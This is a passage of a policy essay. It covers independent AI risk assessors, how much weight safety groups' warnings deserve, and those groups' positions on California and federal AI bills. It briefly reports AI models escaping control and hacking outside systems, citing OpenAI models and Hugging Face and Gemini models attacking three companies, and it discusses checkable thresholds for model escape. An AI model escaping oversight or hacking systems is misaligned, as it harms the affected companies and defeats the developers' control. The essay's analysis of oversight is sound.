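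Companies' acts are easier to interpret when someone outside the company can check them. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

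A regulator who read only the risk report would have known the conclusion but not how weak its support was. That matters because a risk kept low only by models' limited abilities could rise as those abilities improve. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has since given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Under the terms it announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

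The redactions can be large, as they were in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A regulator then has to rely on the assessor's conclusion without seeing much of the basis for it, so the assessor's independence becomes very important. The Massachusetts amendment would require evaluators to judge whether a developer's redactions to its own risk report were appropriate, and to disclose other recent work for the developer. It would also bar developers from making evaluators' pay depend on their findings.

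The arrangements impose what CSET calls installment costs, because the company gives up some secrecy for as long as the assessors stay. They are voluntary for now, so a company with something to hide can end or narrow the assessors' access. If the public knows the original terms, doing so is a warning, much like refusing to disclose evidence that a regulator knows the company has.

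## Blanket positions among AI safety groups

Assessors like METR can examine an AI company from the inside, but most safety groups have to rely on public information. A group that calls every model dangerous or every compromise worthless tells regulators as little about a specific case as a trade association that opposes every rule.

### The charge that safety advocates cry wolf

Critics say advocates have raised so many false alarms about AI that nobody should trust the next one. Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Some campaigners against AI's harms agree. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) lists years of warnings from people in the industry, including fears of losing control of AI, and concludes that none came true.

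Three of the warnings critics mention have held up to different degrees. The first is that one model would pull far ahead of the rest. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces Sacks's argument that "doomers" expected the leading model to improve itself and quickly become superintelligent, but that the leading models instead performed similarly and kept overtaking one another. That was true in 2025, and American labs are still rarely more than a few months apart. But the warning was about what would happen once AI could improve itself rapidly, so close competition before that point is only weak evidence against it.

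The second warning came in March 2023, when an open letter asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories feared losing control of civilization. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that none of the executives who signed the letter kept to the pause. Developers have since released many stronger models without such a disaster. The letter gave no date or probability for one, so nobody can score it as a forecast, but GPT-4 now looks like much too early a point to pause.

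The third warning, that developers would lose control of their models, has come true in a limited form. OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026), Google disclosed in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but Jones was wrong to write in October that no such warning had come true. A year before the OpenAI hack, safety groups were sponsoring a version of SB 53 that would have required developers to report harmful losses of control.

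Critics also complain that some warnings can't be proved wrong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book lacks the evidence to support its title. They have a stake in the dispute because they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Still, nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so years without a disaster can't count against the book's claim. Regulators could test the claim only if its supporters also predicted something observable before superintelligence is built.

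### Why a run of false alarms can prove little

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* answers the cry-wolf charge with the example of a doctor whose patient keeps taking larger doses of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient is fine. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The earlier warnings were reasonable because the doctor never said any of those doses would certainly kill.

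How much trust a false alarm should cost depends on how confident the warning was. Suppose a regulator thinks a group is equally likely to be right or wrong that each new generation of models has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe. If the group is wrong, the risk is practically zero. After *n* generations without a catastrophe, the chance that the group is right is

$$\frac{(1-r)^n}{(1-r)^n+1}$$

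| Risk the group claims per generation | Chance it is right after 3 quiet generations | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Astral Codex Ten calculates that a group claiming a 2% risk of catastrophe from each generation of AI loses almost no credibility after three false alarms. Even if the group is right, there is an 82% chance that ten generations will pass without a catastrophe. A group claiming a 90% risk should lose nearly all its credibility after three false alarms.

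Some prominent warnings are closer to the top of the table. According to Jones, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans in roughly the next ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, so one year without such a catastrophe is hardly any evidence against his estimate.

As in the road-salting example, false alarms can be worth tolerating. According to the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, if a disaster is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, preventing it is worth up to 99 false alarms.

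Both replies explain why a regulator might take precautions, but neither makes a blanket warning informative. If a group gives the same 2% estimate for every model, the regulator can use it to decide how much to spend on testing, but not which model to test first.

The doctor's argument also requires a reason to think the risk is rising. Astral Codex Ten contrasts the doctor with someone who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. That danger doesn't automatically grow with each election, so the prediction deserves less patience. AI models become more capable over time, so the comparison with rising doses is plausible, though better safeguards could offset some of the danger.

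### Positions on weaker and stronger bills

Brennan, Kak and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power. In June 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, they argued in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025) that weak regulation is as bad as none. Taken literally, that slogan can't help a legislator choose between two weak bills.

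The argument behind the slogan is more selective. Brennan and colleagues mainly feared a federal law that would require basic disclosure and stop states from going further. They called disclosure necessary and urgent, and listed stronger rules they wanted, including testing before release and bans on the worst uses of AI. A legislator could infer that they objected to overriding state laws far more than to disclosure. They did not say how strong a federal law would have to be to justify an override.

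As evidence that weak laws do harm, they cite a Washington state law on facial recognition that passed with Microsoft's support. The law made audits optional, while many advocates had wanted to ban police from using the technology. This shows that a company may back a weak law when it faces a stricter one. But the weak law could have been as bad as no law only if it prevented a stricter one from passing, and they offer no evidence that it did.

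SB 1047's sponsors were more willing to bargain. According to the California State Senate, they were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, credits the August 2024 amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, one amendment required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and another protected open-source models.

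After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, some of its supporters talked of joining unions and other AI critics to back a much broader bill. Dean Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills instead. Astral Codex Ten quoted the slogan "That already was the compromise" and doubted that splitting the bill would win anyone over.

Two of the three sponsors nevertheless later backed a weaker bill, SB 53. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, sponsored it with Economic Security California Action and a new partner, the Secure AI Project. All three remained sponsors after legislators cut the bill further in September. By then, according to a California State Assembly analysis, developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. Economic Security California Action celebrated the result in *Victory! Governor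 Signs SB 53* (2025). The doubts about compromise also proved partly wrong, since Ball praised the drafting of SB 53 and three trade associations softened their opposition.

The sponsors' behavior shows that they preferred a law limited mostly to disclosure and incident reports over no law. It doesn't show how much they thought the cuts had reduced the law's safety benefits. Legislators could have learned more by asking the sponsors which cut would make them withdraw their support.

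### The demands on Congress in 2026

In June 2026, a bipartisan group of House members released a draft bill that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the override. His objection was selective and came with a stated condition, that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called overriding state laws a "generational mistake".

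Both groups were among the 20 organizations that wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. Their letter, which ARI (2026) posted, sets out three minimum demands: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond federal law. The signatories also wanted protections for whistleblowers and for children who use chatbots, but did not make these part of the minimum. Legislators can therefore tell which demands matter most and compare them with a bill:

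| Proposal | Binding standards set by government | Mandatory independent audits | States free to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, developers write their own plans | No | Yes, though it overrides local rules |
| House draft, June 2026 | Partly, with penalties but company-written frameworks | Its sponsors promised auditing standards | No, for three years |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and power to block models | Negotiators disagreed over who would run the tests | No |

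Encode AI and the Secure AI Project signed the letter even though SB 53, which they had sponsored, fails the first two tests. The reason may be that SB 53 took no power away from other states, while a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. If so, the groups were judging each bill partly by what it would replace, as Steinhauser had proposed.

Both federal drafts fail the third test, and so do the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked bill. The signatories could therefore oppose all four and look like blanket opponents, even though they might object to only one clause. A legislator could find out by asking whether they would support the Senate draft without the override.

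The letter is less clear about what the groups would trade. The signatories asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards, which suggests that they might let Congress override state laws in return for a strong federal law. But they also made states' freedom to go further part of the minimum, which would rule out any such deal. Senators were drafting such a deal and needed to know which position the groups held.

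Safety groups were also skeptical of the Senate talks because they feared the bill would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). The talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, attributed the stall to the lack of a bipartisan agreement on the bill. The groups' minimum demands therefore had not yet been tested against a final text.

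### How safety groups differ from companies

Safety groups have much less private evidence than developers. A developer that objects to a rule without giving cost figures may be hiding low ones, but a safety group that offers no test results usually has none. Groups may not even have seen the policy they are judging. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. Two days before the coalition's letter, Stan reported that the Senate negotiators had not published their draft either. Regulators should therefore hold vagueness against a safety group less than against a developer that has read the bill and knows its own costs.

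The groups' financial stake is harder to judge. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blames hostility to AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accuses industry insiders of promoting such claims but concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve skepticism. A safety group doesn't lose sales when a bill fails, but it may lose donors who stop worrying about AI.

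Kayser-Bril, of the civil society group AlgorithmWatch, suspects instead that AI companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts without company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that people can hold this fear without being paid to, but it can't show whether a particular group exaggerates the danger of a particular model.

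If a safety group's mistaken warning leads to an unnecessary rule, developers pay for it, while the group loses at most some credibility. Worldspiritsockpuppet thinks this loss is already large enough to do harm, because people who see real risks keep quiet for fear of being wrong once. That may be less true of a campaign whose donors expect alarm than of a researcher who needs colleagues' respect.

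When a company predicts that a rule will ruin it, regulators can check the prediction only by adopting the rule. But a safety group's prediction that disaster will follow without the rule is tested most clearly if regulators don't adopt it. If they do, a decade without a disaster could mean that the rule worked or that it was never needed.

### Making a warning checkable

The September letter is much more specific about remedies than about danger. The signatories wrote that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", but gave no probability, date or level of capability. They cited the summer's incidents as evidence, but a legislator couldn't tell from the letter what evidence would have made them less worried.

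A group could make a warning about escaping models checkable in any of these ways:

| What the group names | Example |
|---|---|
| A threshold | The danger becomes serious once a model can escape a standard test environment without human help |
| A date | Another developer will report such an escape by the end of 2027 |
| A test result | The model escaped in 3 of 20 trials, and other researchers can repeat them |
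| A condition for withdrawal | The group will drop its objection if independent evaluators see no escapes in 200 trials |

If a model never escaped in 200 independent trials, evaluators could be 95% confident that it escapes less than 1.5% of the time under those conditions. A developer could still dispute whether the conditions were realistic, but both sides could then measure what they disagreed about.

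Worldspiritsockpuppet proposes scoring the track records of people and movements that issue warnings. Warnings about extinction would take far too long to score, but smaller incidents happen often enough. If a group gives 20 separate incidents a 10% chance each, about two should occur. If none do, the group's estimates may still be right, since that would happen 12% of the time by chance. If ten do, its estimates were probably too low.

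Campaigns probably find it hardest to say what would make them withdraw an objection, because opponents will quote that condition as soon as they think they have met it. The doctor in Astral Codex Ten's example comes close to doing this, conceding after each dose that the amount was safe and then warning about the next. If a safety group publicly cleared some models, regulators would have a reason to look harder at the others.
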